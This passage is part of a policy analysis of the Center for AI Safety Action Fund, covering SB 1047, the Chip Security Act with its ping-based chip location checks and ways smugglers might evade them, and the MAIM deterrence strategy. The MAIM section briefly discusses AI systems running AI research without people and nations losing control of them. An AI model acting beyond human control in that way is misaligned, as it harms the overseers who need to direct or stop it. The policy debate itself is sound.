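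The best evidence is the AI Policy Institute poll described in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. Ball opposed the bill and helped write the questions, so the wording is unlikely to have favored it much. USC Today also reported that voters supported the bill in a university poll. A clear majority of Californians probably liked the idea once they heard it described, but 62% isn't a vast majority, and few of them probably knew much about the bill beforehand.

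### The votes and the veto

The state senate first passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1. The assembly passed it in late August, and the senate then approved the amended version, with opposition up from one vote to nine. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gave the assembly vote as 49 to 15, and the office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* gave the final senate vote as 29 to 9. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists 48 to 16 on 28 August and 30 to 9 on 29 August. One changed vote in the assembly and one added vote in the senate would explain the differences, which did not affect either result.

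Newsom vetoed the bill a month later. He argued that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also worried that the bill would hold back useful innovation.

Wiener complained that the governor thought the bill went both too far and not far enough. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, his office also said Newsom's staff hadn't raised these points while there was time to change the text. Wiener had told Goldman in July that he would welcome the governor's feedback.

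Astral Codex Ten dismissed the argument about small models as one that nobody held. Yet Calvin had told 80,000 Hours a few weeks earlier that it was fair to object that the threshold would miss some dangerous models. He still thought the state should regulate the models it could reach, while Newsom thought a partial law might do harm by reassuring people. Newsom's argument would have been more convincing if he had proposed a way to cover dangerous small models without burdening the many harmless ones.

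The blog's sources instead blamed the veto on pressure from wealthy technology investors, especially Ron Conway, who had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a 2021 recall election. That is plausible, but the blog offers no direct evidence that this pressure was decisive.

### After the veto

Calvin said after the veto that the Action Fund would keep "advocating fiercely for AI safety in California". In 2025, Wiener introduced SB 53, a related bill on advanced AI, which Newsom signed that September. A Lawfare episode in October 2025 discussed what Wiener had learned from the fight over SB 1047.

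California's lobbying reports should show whether the Action Fund lobbied on SB 53 or another state bill, since organizations that pay lobbyists there have to report their spending and the bills they tried to influence. The 2024 reports could also show whether work on SB 1047 explains the gap in the Action Fund's outside lobbying fees that year.

Congress could make a future version of SB 1047 unenforceable by passing a law that overrides state rules on AI, which is known as federal preemption. In his reply to Pelosi, Calvin argued for letting California act while Congress was stalled. Someone who agreed with him could still accept federal preemption if Congress passed strong safety rules of its own.

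## Chip export controls and the Chip Security Act

The Action Fund's latest federal campaign supports the Chip Security Act. The bill would require a way to check whether advanced AI chips sold abroad have ended up in China or another country under a US arms embargo. By early December 2026, leaders in both chambers had agreed to put it in the annual defense bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

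### How controlled chips reach China

Exporters need a license from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send advanced AI chips to China and many other countries. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the Trump administration has let Chinese customers buy, case by case, Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind its Blackwell line.

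Smugglers supply chips that China can't get this way. Typically, a company in a third country orders the chips, names a permitted destination, and then resells them or ships them on. BIS knows where the buyer said the chips would go, but it usually can't tell where they are a year later.

In November 2025 the Justice Department indicted three Chinese nationals for allegedly moving chips to China through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In March 2026 it charged three people over servers and other AI technology worth $2.5 billion. This appears to be the case against a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026), the Super Micro case gave the Chip Security Act new urgency.

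Criminal charges alone do not prove smuggling, but officials responsible for the controls also say that it is real. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, called it "just a fact". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had claimed there was "no evidence" that anyone was diverting chips. There is now strong evidence that he was wrong, but the scale of the smuggling is much less certain.

### The estimate of 140,000 chips

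Smugglers took an estimated 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024, according to *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, a September 2025 post by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The Action Fund repeated the figure in a second post that December and in its March 2026 endorsement of the bill. None of the three gives a method or a range for the number of chips. Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so the number is probably the middle of a wide range.

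The estimate passes some rough checks. It implies a price of about $36,000 to $50,000 per chip, which is plausible for a high-end Nvidia processor. The Action Fund also says that smugglers took more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China in three months of 2025. At that rate, the total would be $4 billion a year, a little below the range for 2024. The $2.5 billion in the March 2026 case is half of that range's low end, although it covers whole servers and perhaps more than one year.

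The Washington Examiner opinion article *Pass the Chip Security Act* described a plot to send China 600 Nvidia chips worth $170 million, or about $283,000 per chip. That is closer to the price of a server containing eight chips, so the 600 may have been servers. If so, the plot involved about 4,800 chips.

The 140,000 figure is therefore an estimate, but a reasonable guide to the order of magnitude. If it is roughly right, smuggling matters a good deal to China. The Action Fund says Huawei, the main Chinese producer, can make only 200,000 AI chips a year, and Huawei's founder has admitted they are a generation behind American ones.

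### What the bill would require

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), S. 1705, on 8 May 2025. A week later Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025), H.R. 3447, with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, and six other members. The two bills were nearly identical.

Congress has since changed the text considerably. The most recent public version is the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga submitted in June 2026 for the defense bill. The final text could differ.

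| | Bills of May 2025 | Huizenga's text of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What companies must be able to check | The chip's location | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern" |
| Deadline for Commerce to require this | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Reports to BIS | License holders must report credible signs of diversion or tampering | Commerce may require a report when a check fails |
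| Later, stronger mechanisms | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Kill switches and geofencing | No clause | Nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require them |
| Waiver | None | Commerce can waive the rules if they harm US competitiveness and meet other conditions |

The bill identifies chips by their numbers on the government's export control list, mainly 3A090 for advanced processors and 4A090 for computers that contain them. The June text covers only products designed or marketed for data centers. It excludes ordinary central processors, chips that mainly route network traffic, and any chip in the United States. A "destination of concern" is a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country the Commerce Department adds.

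A company could comply in several ways. An auditor could visit the data center and count the chips. An American-headquartered company could attest that it still controls them, if Commerce accepts that its control is continuous and secure. The chip could also respond to a signal from a server at a known location, a method called ping-based location verification. Commerce could accept other methods and set different rules for different regions or companies.

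Audits and attestations need no network connection. They are meant for places such as air-gapped data centers, which operators isolate from outside networks for security.

The reporting rule has become weaker over time. The original bills required a license holder to tell BIS promptly if it had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to a different user, or had been tampered with. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), still required a report whenever a check failed to confirm that a chip hadn't been diverted. By June, the bill let Commerce decide whether to require such reports.

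The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that BIS would need about ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. That figure excludes chipmakers' costs. The office didn't count the security mechanisms as a cost imposed on companies, because exporters already need licenses and have no automatic right to them.

### The bill's course through Congress

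By July 2025, the House sponsors had a revised draft with longer deadlines and more ways to comply. At the end of August, Huizenga prepared a similar text, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), for that year's defense bill. The attempt evidently failed, since the House committee was still considering the Chip Security Act as a separate bill in March 2026. Nvidia led a campaign in 2025 to remove another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defense bill. Senator Jim Banks, who wrote the GAIN AI Act, claims that Nvidia spent $5 million on the campaign. If so, that was about sixteen times what the Action Fund reported spending on all its federal lobbying in 2025.

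The Action Fund endorsed the Chip Security Act on 2 March 2026. The next day, FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) told members of Congress that the Foreign Affairs Committee would take up the bill at its next meeting. The Action Fund therefore probably timed its endorsement for that meeting.

The committee approved the bill on 26 March. Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote, but The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*, a page that tracks the bill, lists a recorded vote of 42 to 0. A recorded vote after Bloomberg's article came out would explain the difference. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Huizenga said the bill had benefited from the Trump administration's technical advice and from industry feedback.

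Supporters then tried the defense bill again, because Congress passes one every year. Huizenga submitted his amendment on 28 June. In mid-July, *Tech* (2026), a news item posted by the Office of Senator Banks, reported that the Senate's version would probably include the Chip Security Act and two related bills.

Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker who had to agree to include the three bills in the final package. He agreed in early December, according to unnamed people who spoke to Eastland. They said the bills had changed very little during the negotiations, when the White House usually lobbies for its final changes. Both chambers still had to pass the package.

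### How a ping shows where a chip is

Ping-based verification uses the time a signal takes to travel:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret cryptographic key and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the random number prevents anyone from preparing the reply in advance.
3. The server measures how long the exchange took.
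4. It multiplies half of that time by the speed of the signal to get the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The Action Fund says this method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 kilometers). A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the reply must arrive within 0.8 milliseconds, the time needed for a 160-kilometer round trip.

Real networks are slower than this because cables rarely run straight, routers delay traffic, and the chip takes time to sign its reply. If these delays add 2 milliseconds, the exchange takes 2.8 milliseconds, and the server can conclude only that the chip is within 280 kilometers. A circle of that radius around Hanoi includes part of southern China, though one around Singapore contains no Chinese territory. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, or combine results from several landmarks, but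 it can place the chip within 50 miles only if a landmark is nearby and the connection is fast.

Delaying a reply can only make a chip look farther away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server there over fiber. Its owner could slow the reply down but couldn't make it arrive in 0.8 milliseconds. A radio link could shorten the response time slightly, since radio signals travel at almost 300 kilometers per millisecond. A reply in 0.8 milliseconds would therefore prove only that the chip was within about 120 kilometers.

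Relaying the message through a computer in Singapore wouldn't work either, because the chip in Shenzhen would still have to sign it. A smuggler would need to copy the chip's secret key to a machine near the landmark, break into the landmark server, or find a flaw in the software. All of these are possible, though harder than forging a shipping document, and a method that worked on one chip could work on many.

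Smugglers could also disconnect the chip. The server would then get no response, but a power cut or a broken cable could have the same effect. Someone would have to find out the cause, so the method depends heavily on the reporting rule that the June text made optional.

The method also can't show who is using a chip. A Chinese company that rents computing power in a Malaysian data center can train a model there without moving any hardware, so every chip would pass the test. Another of the three bills, the AI Overwatch Act, deals with this remote access.

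### Backdoors and kill switches

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's December 2025 post *The Chip Security Act* lists seven objections to the bill, with the Action Fund's replies. Nvidia objected that the government shouldn't put backdoors (hidden ways into a system), kill switches (ways to disable a system remotely) or spyware into chips.

The Action Fund replied that the ping method needs none of these. It would be a software update that measures signal times and could not access, slow or stop the chip's computations. The comparison with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device that let the government read private messages, fails for the same reason. This is a good answer for the ping method.

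The Action Fund overstated the bill's effect when it wrote that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The clause it quoted limits what the Act can be read to require. Commerce could still try to require a kill switch under another law, and a chipmaker could install one voluntarily. The June 2026 text adds that the Act doesn't limit Commerce's other enforcement powers.

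The clause also wasn't in the bill before the House in December 2025. AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), a copy collected that October, doesn't contain it. The clause came from the sponsors' revised drafts and appears as early as 15 July, in the U.S. House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025). The Action Fund was describing a version that the committee hadn't yet adopted.

The original bills gave critics better grounds for concern. They would have required Commerce to study ways "to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, and later to mandate any additional mechanisms it considered appropriate. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* interpreted this as covering kill switches and deliberate slowdowns. That interpretation was fair, and the sponsors removed this part of the study in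 July.

### New vulnerabilities and privacy

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also warned that the tracking mechanism could give attackers a way in. The Action Fund answered that modern AI chips can already prove their identity and settings to an outside computer, and that adding location to this process would create no new hardware vulnerabilities.

That leaves out flaws in the software, which any update can introduce. The bill requires a study of this risk, but its later text weakens the protection against it. Under the August 2025 draft, nothing in the measure required a mechanism that would "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. The June 2026 text changed this to "meaningfully undermine". The danger is probably small for a narrow, well-tested program, but the Action Fund didn't show that it was absent.

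Its answer reassured chip owners that they would control the location software, but a smuggler can also be an owner, and software that owners can freely alter won't catch the dishonest ones. A reliable system has to keep at least the secret key out of the owner's reach.

On privacy, the Action Fund pointed out that operators already record the temperature and power use of every chip, which can reveal more about their work than a rough location would. It also said that companies would hold the location data and contact the government only if they found evidence of diversion or tampering. Both points are reasonable, but the Action Fund went too far in claiming that the bill doesn't permit government surveillance. Every version lets Commerce verify a chip's location itself and keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it.

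### Feasibility

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade groups had similarly argued in 2025 that the technology should be tested worldwide before the law required it.

The Action Fund replied that Nvidia had already described software-based location verification as "technically feasible to develop" and that prototypes worked on Nvidia's H100 chips. It called the demand for worldwide testing a Catch-22 because opponents of deployment were citing the lack of deployment as evidence against the technology.

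Later events mostly support the Action Fund. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a chip-monitoring tool that can indicate which country a chip is in. Foster said in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarized an MIT Technology Review interview. Foster is a sponsor of the bill, Nvidia didn't confirm his account, and nothing was in writing. But soon afterward Nvidia said it would require foreign companies that rent out AI computing to use Fleet Intelligence, so that the US government could audit chip locations.

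A system that works against a determined smuggler is harder to build than one that works for cooperative customers. The trade groups' concern about testing was reasonable, but they could have raised it without opposing the bill. The bill requires only techniques that are feasible when it becomes law, and a company can always send an auditor to count chips.

Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, points out that "periodic" audits aren't necessarily random or unannounced, so a dishonest owner could prepare for them. The Action Fund cited audits as its answer for air-gapped data centers. Audits do make compliance possible there, but they would probably catch less smuggling than a working ping system.

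### Lost sales

Trade associations also argued that tracking would make American chips less attractive to foreign buyers. The Information Technology Industry Council, which had sided with the Action Fund in the campaign to authorize AISI, said tracking could make American chip companies less competitive.

The Action Fund answered that the government must otherwise either restrict sales to countries where smuggling is likely, which encourages them to buy Chinese chips, or allow the sales and accept the smuggling. If companies can show where their chips are, BIS can approve more exports. The Action Fund suggested that chipmakers object because they profit from smuggled chips too. A month after David Sacks, the White House adviser, attacked groups like it, the Action Fund quoted him on companies that "turn a blind eye".

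The argument about exports works only if BIS loosens its controls. The June text requires Commerce to report any recommendations it has for greater flexibility, but not to act on them. The Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to increase the number of license applications that BIS denies. This estimate counts against the Action Fund's claim that the bill would deliver both security and competitiveness, though it doesn't settle the long-term effect on sales.

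The trade associations' claim is also uncertain. Many foreign buyers would probably accept a rough location check to get the best chips, especially if every American supplier had to require one. If they didn't, Commerce could use the waiver in the June text, though it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

### The Action Fund's support for geofencing

The Action Fund supported geofencing, the use of virtual boundaries, even as it told critics that the bill couldn't be read to require it. Its *Action Fund Policy Priorities* calls for "hardware-level geofencing" so that chips "become unusable if they end up in unauthorized countries".

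The two positions can be compatible, since an organization can want geofencing eventually and still support a bill that doesn't include it. It may also distinguish an automatic geofence from a kill switch that an official could use at any time. The same list calls for international cooperation to keep backdoors out of AI chips.

But the Action Fund's December reply went beyond what the bill required. After quoting Nvidia's wish for chips without backdoors, kill switches or spyware, the Action Fund wrote, "Neither do we", meaning that it didn't want them either. For a chip's owner, a geofence that disables the chip is little different in practice from a kill switch, and the bill's wording treats both as examples of a mechanism that hinders how a chip works.

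The priorities page may be out of date. It still refers to AI safety institutes, a name the United States dropped in 2025, so the Action Fund may have written it before the bill existed. If the Action Fund has changed its mind about geofencing, it should have removed the item, which was still on the list in July 2026. The list also calls for a registry of advanced chips, which is hard to reconcile with the Action Fund's assurance that location data would stay with companies.

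This matters because some opponents see location tracking as a first step toward remote control. Foster gave them more reason to think so in November 2026, when he said he would propose a stricter bill in the new year. It would require advanced chips to have a license to operate, and someone would have to verify that license before a chip could connect. The Action Fund could make a serious case for such a system, since it would make smuggled chips useless instead of just reporting them missing. But the group would have to answer Nvidia's objection again, and it could no longer reply that chips would keep working wherever they went.

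### Other supporters of the bill

The Action Fund was a small part of a broad coalition. Most of the bill's prominent supporters see China as a military and economic rival. They include FDD Action, the lobbying affiliate of a hawkish foreign policy think tank. FDD Action pressed committee members again the day before the vote (FDD Action, *Action Alert*, 2026). The House's special committee on China also supported the bill, as did Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who often criticizes large technology companies.

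Three security companies, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, wrote to congressional leaders in favor of the bill. They argued that better verification would speed up export approvals and increase chip sales. They also acknowledged that they would benefit because they develop location technology, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), in which the Russian state news agency Sputnik summarized an NBC report.

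The Action Fund's endorsement thanked five House members for leading on the bill. It left out Foster, the lead Democrat, and gave John Moolenaar, the chairman of the China committee, the wrong first name. These mistakes are weak evidence, from one short statement, that the Action Fund wasn't especially close to the people drafting the bill. It had been thinking about chip enforcement since at least March 2025, when it suggested that AISI could take on some of the work.

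Some people who fear AI itself support the bill for another reason. Rehman thinks its deadlines are too slow for the pace of AI development, and wants Commerce to be required to record where chips are, because the records could later help verify an international treaty on AI. The Action Fund's posts about the bill are about smuggling, China's military and American competitiveness, and do not make this argument.

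## How its public message differs from that of CAIS

The Action Fund and CAIS at first described themselves in nearly the same words. CAIS still presents itself as a charity working on societal-scale risks, while the Action Fund now presents itself as a defender of American leadership in AI. Even so, the Action Fund took much of its new program from a paper that CAIS's director co-wrote.

### Missions, risks and audiences

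CAIS has hardly changed how it describes itself. An April 2024 copy of its *Terms of Service* and its November 2026 homepage, *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, use the same phrase to describe it. The homepage still features the 2023 extinction statement, which now has more than 700 signatories.

The Action Fund also used that phrase in its first year, according to Cause IQ. By July 2026, it had a different mission on its homepage.

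| Date | Organization | How it described its aim |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Action Fund | Policies that "reduce societal-scale risks" from AI |
| April 2024 | CAIS | Reducing "societal-scale risks" through research, field-building and safety standards |
| May 2025 | Action Fund | Maximizing AI's benefits "while minimizing its global-scale risks" |
| July 2026 | Action Fund | Policies that "maintain U.S. leadership in AI" and protect against national security threats |
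| November 2026 | CAIS | Reducing "societal-scale risks" through research, field-building and advocacy for safety standards |

The Action Fund's site still uses some of the older language. In July 2026, its homepage asked for donations to "reduce global-scale risk" rather than to keep America ahead. This may reflect who donates, since the group's one known large donor, Jaan Tallinn, also sits on the board of CAIS.

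The two organizations also address different audiences. CAIS mostly asks students, researchers and the general public to learn about AI risks or work on them. The Action Fund asks Congress and the administration for laws and money. It says it brings together lawmakers, business leaders, national security experts and engineers to build support for "bipartisan AI policy".

The two groups also name somewhat different dangers. CAIS's online course covers malicious use, competitive pressures and loss of control, in which people could no longer direct or stop an AI system. The Action Fund's published priorities include malicious use but don't mention loss of control. CAIS teaches that competitive pressure is a source of risk, while the Action Fund wants to help the United States compete.

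### The four published priorities

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund sets out its program on a priorities page that opened with the same text in May 2025 and January 2026.

The United States depends almost entirely on factories in Taiwan for its AI chips. The Action Fund argues that a Chinese invasion would cut off that supply while China kept building its own. It supports federal funding for American chipmakers, easier immigration for highly skilled workers and faster permits for factories, all of which a chip company with no interest in AI safety could support.

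**Compute security.** The Action Fund wants stronger export controls, including a public-private foundation to help the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforce them. It also proposes geofencing and a chip registry, which go further than the Chip Security Act.

The page comes closest to SB 1047 on malicious use. It calls for whistleblower protections, as the bill did, and for "know-your-customer" reporting by companies that provide advanced AI models. But it doesn't mention audits or liability, only "robust measures" to reduce national security risks, which could mean compulsory testing or almost no requirements.

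On global cooperation, the Action Fund wants the United States to lead the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, coordinate chip controls with other countries and take part in bodies that set technical standards. Its page mentions China as a competitor but doesn't propose talks with it.

### The Superintelligence Strategy

CAIS published a much more ambitious program on 5 March 2025. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out how governments should prepare for superintelligence, defined as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data for AI models.

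Their best-known proposal is a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks later restated the reasoning with Adam Khoja, a CAIS researcher. As Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A country that alone possessed superintelligence could develop new weapons so fast that even a nuclear-armed rival might be unable to resist it.
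2. Its rivals couldn't rely on a promise that it would use the technology peacefully.
3. They would therefore have a strong reason to sabotage its project before it succeeded.
4. They could probably do so, because the largest AI projects need huge data centers, fragile supply chains and computer systems that skilled spies can enter.
5. Governments should turn this likely but disorderly sabotage into a predictable threat that discourages anyone from making the attempt.

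*Superintelligence Strategy* aims chiefly to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. A country might gain an overwhelming lead this way, or it might lose control of what it had built. Losing control would endanger its allies as well as its enemies. CAIS's concern about uncontrolled AI is thus part of the case for deterrence.

Under MAIM, governments would tell each other which projects they considered intolerable and respond to them in steps, starting with milder forms of sabotage. They would avoid protecting their own data centers so heavily that a rival thought they were preparing to seek dominance. Eventually they would let each other check their activities, for example by inspecting data centers and verifying where chips are located.

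The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine under which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. But the threat in MAIM is to stop an AI project before it is finished, rather than to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are calling for attacks.

The strategy has two other parts. Nonproliferation means keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Competitiveness includes making chips in the United States and writing laws for AI agents, which are systems that act with little supervision. *Superintelligence Strategy* also discusses mandatory testing and legal liability for developers, both central to the earlier fight over SB 1047.

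Hendrycks took the argument beyond AI research by discussing it on a Lawfare podcast. The Daily Caller News Foundation covered it for a conservative audience in *Defense, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Unleash A New Cold War*. CAIS also summarized it in its *AI Safety Newsletter #49*.

### From the paper to the Action Plan

The Action Fund endorsed the strategy the day after it came out. In its *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*, Krovi described the strategy as "a call to action" and the "most implementable approach yet" to national security in the age of AI. The statement identifies Hendrycks as a co-author but doesn't mention that he was also the Action Fund's president.

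Krovi endorsed all three parts. The accompanying summary highlighted preventive sabotage, the protection of chips and information, domestic chip manufacturing and laws for AI agents. It mentioned the difficulty of controlling autonomous AI systems but left out mandatory testing and liability.

On 18 March the Center for AI Safety Action Fund used the same three-part structure in its recommendations for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, but it changed the idea of deterrence. In the paper, any country that made a bid for dominance, including the United States, could expect sabotage. In its published summary, the Action Fund instead said that "the U.S. and its allies" should deter their competitors, and it proposed more intelligence on foreign AI projects and better offensive cyber capabilities. The summary didn't mention that American projects would face the same threat, or that Washington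 should avoid protecting them too heavily.

This is a large omission, because the paper describes a situation in which neither side dares to win the race, yet an American official could support the Action Fund's version as a way for the United States to win.

The administration published its plan on 23 July 2025. The table compares it with the Action Fund's requests, except for the proposal for AISI. The plan's text comes mainly from AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

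| What the Action Fund requested | What the administration decided |
|---|---|
| Mandatory location verification for advanced chips | Explore the use of location verification |
| More intelligence on foreign frontier AI | Collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects |
| Stronger reporting requirements for AI developers | Look for federal rules that hinder AI and revise or repeal them |
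| Guaranteed supply chains for drones and robots | Meet with industry to identify supply chain problems |
| Immigration pathways for AI experts | Train American workers for jobs involving AI |

The administration came closest to the Action Fund's position on intelligence. On chips and drones, it moved in the direction the Action Fund wanted, but not as far. It took nearly the opposite approach to developers, complaining that President Biden's order on AI had foreshadowed an "onerous regulatory regime".

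None of this shows that the Action Fund influenced the plan. Officials already had reasons to spy on foreign AI projects and tighten chip controls, and other groups had submitted some of the same advice. An earlier draft of the plan, or an official's account of who suggested what, would be better evidence.

The Action Fund's next public step, announced on 29 April 2025 in *Joining the ASAP Coalition*, was similar. It joined the American Science Acceleration Project, which aims to make American science ten times faster by 2030. Senators Mike Rounds and Martin Heinrich, who led the project, had both backed AISI's first funding, so the Action Fund may have joined partly to stay close to two useful allies. The announcement called for "bold, responsible investments" in AI and computing, an unusual request for an AI safety group, though it also mentioned biosecurity and protecting national security.

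### Whether the aims changed or only the words

One explanation is that the Action Fund translated its old concerns into language that a Republican government would accept. The administration had made clear what it wanted to hear. NITRD, the federal office that collected the comments on the plan, wrote in *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information* that the goal was to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance".

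Other groups concerned with AI risk adapted similarly. ARI (2025) promised policies that would make AI "a force for national strength". The Center for AI Policy's *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025) opened by agreeing with the White House about American leadership. The *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, offered ways to "deny advantages to adversaries".

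Location verification is the best example of a policy with two different explanations. Hendrycks and Khoja want it partly because governments could use it to check compliance with an agreement on superintelligence, while the Action Fund defends it as a way to catch smugglers. If Congress requires it to catch smugglers, governments could still use it to check compliance with such an agreement.

The Action Fund also asked for stronger reporting by developers, which would give the government a better view of dangerous capabilities. The administration was unlikely to welcome this request, and a group interested only in pleasing Republicans would probably have left it out.

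The Action Fund also changed the substance of the message, not just its wording, because its summary left out loss of control altogether. Other groups raised such concerns in patriotic language. ARI told the administration that powerful AI should "stay under human control", and the Center for AI Policy called today's AI "fundamentally insecure and unreliable". The administration itself discussed the subject in its plan, where it admitted that the inner workings of advanced AI are "poorly understood" and proposed research on how to interpret and control it.

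The Action Fund's requests also changed. In 2024 it campaigned to put safety duties on American developers, but most of its 2025 recommendations concerned chips, foreign rivals and industrial strength. It is hard to connect drone supply chains to anything in the extinction statement. None of the posts on its list from March 2025 to March 2026 is about SB 1047 or a successor to it.

The shift may also have begun before the Republicans took office. When the California senate passed SB 1047 in 2024, the Action Fund's Nathan Calvin talked about legal clarity, innovation and California "leading the way" in a statement praising the bill, quoted by InfluenceWatch. The national security argument came from CAIS's own director, so it can't just be a lobbying message from the Action Fund. CAIS kept its mission statement while its policy research moved toward rivalry between states, work it continued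 in May 2026 with a paper called *AI Deterrence by Betrayal*.

The most likely explanation is that Hendrycks, who seems to have come to see competition between governments as a major part of the danger, changed his strategy, and the Action Fund then promoted the parts of it that policymakers in Washington were most willing to accept. Its concern about catastrophe probably survived, but its public agenda became narrower. A good test would be whether it backs safety duties for developers the next time a bill that includes them has a real chance of passing Congress.

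### Criticism of the competitive framing

Talk of a race can make a race more likely. If American officials believe that the country with the best AI will dominate the others, they have less reason to slow down for safety tests, and Chinese officials who hear them have less reason to trust any offer of restraint. The blogger Zvi pointed out in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that strategic competition increases the other risks in the paper, misuse by rogue actors and loss of control.

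An online forum post, *Superintelligence Strategy: A Pragmatic Path to… Doom?*, argued that Hendrycks and his co-authors, given their influence, should have called clearly for a peaceful, diplomatic solution. Its writer accepted that a ban on dangerous AI development might be hard to enforce but thought the stakes made the attempt necessary.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that wary governments won't accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect cheating and stop it. They argue that the threat of sabotage gives rivals a reason to negotiate and then enforces any agreement they reach. This is a reasonable defense of the paper but a weaker one of the Action Fund, because the fund's summary of its recommendations kept the threat of sabotage and the race but left out the negotiations.

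### Criticism of the deterrence argument

Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the research organization RAND, and his colleagues questioned whether the threat of sabotage would deter a country from continuing its AI program. (He is not the Rehman who criticized the Chip Security Act.) They argued that the country loses the program whether it gives it up or a rival destroys it, but if it carries on, the sabotage might fail. Carrying on therefore looks like the better choice, unless the sabotage would make the country lose more than the program itself.

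Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a country determined to race. Such a country would have to spend money protecting its data centers, which would slow its research, and ignoring repeated warnings would reveal its intentions. Its rivals could then consider stronger action. This is a fair answer, but it shifts the argument from deterring a project to delaying it, and it relies on threats well beyond sabotage, which are much more dangerous to carry out.

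David Abecassis, another critic, suggested that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, too short for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years, but don't identify them. They add that inspections would let governments agree on earlier limits. Inspections would help, but they require the cooperation that deterrence is supposed to bring about.

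The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) favors an international halt to the most dangerous AI development. Its *Refining MAIM* compares MAIM with a 2023 proposal by MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, for a moratorium that countries would enforce with airstrikes on illegal data centers if necessary. MIRI raised a related problem, which is that such proposals work only if outsiders can at some point both see AI progress and stop it. MIRI thinks MAIM must change to meet the conditions for deterrence.

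**Whether the threat makes war more likely.** A government acting on poor intelligence could attack a harmless project. The forum post *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* claimed that MAIM is unstable because at least one side could always do better by changing its strategy, and that its uncertainty would encourage miscalculation.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics who make such points are really objecting to the race for superintelligence, because governments would consider sabotage with or without a doctrine. They argue that clear warnings and inspections would then make mistakes less likely. Their reply assumes that governments are already alarmed, which Wildeford, among other critics, doubts in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. He and Oscar Delaney also questioned whether the United States or China could gain a decisive lead, since the two countries'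 AI systems were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could quickly turn a small lead into a large one, and that intelligence agencies don't need much persuading to spy on a rival or prepare cyberattacks. If Hendrycks and Khoja are wrong about this, publicizing MAIM could give governments an idea they wouldn't otherwise have acted on.

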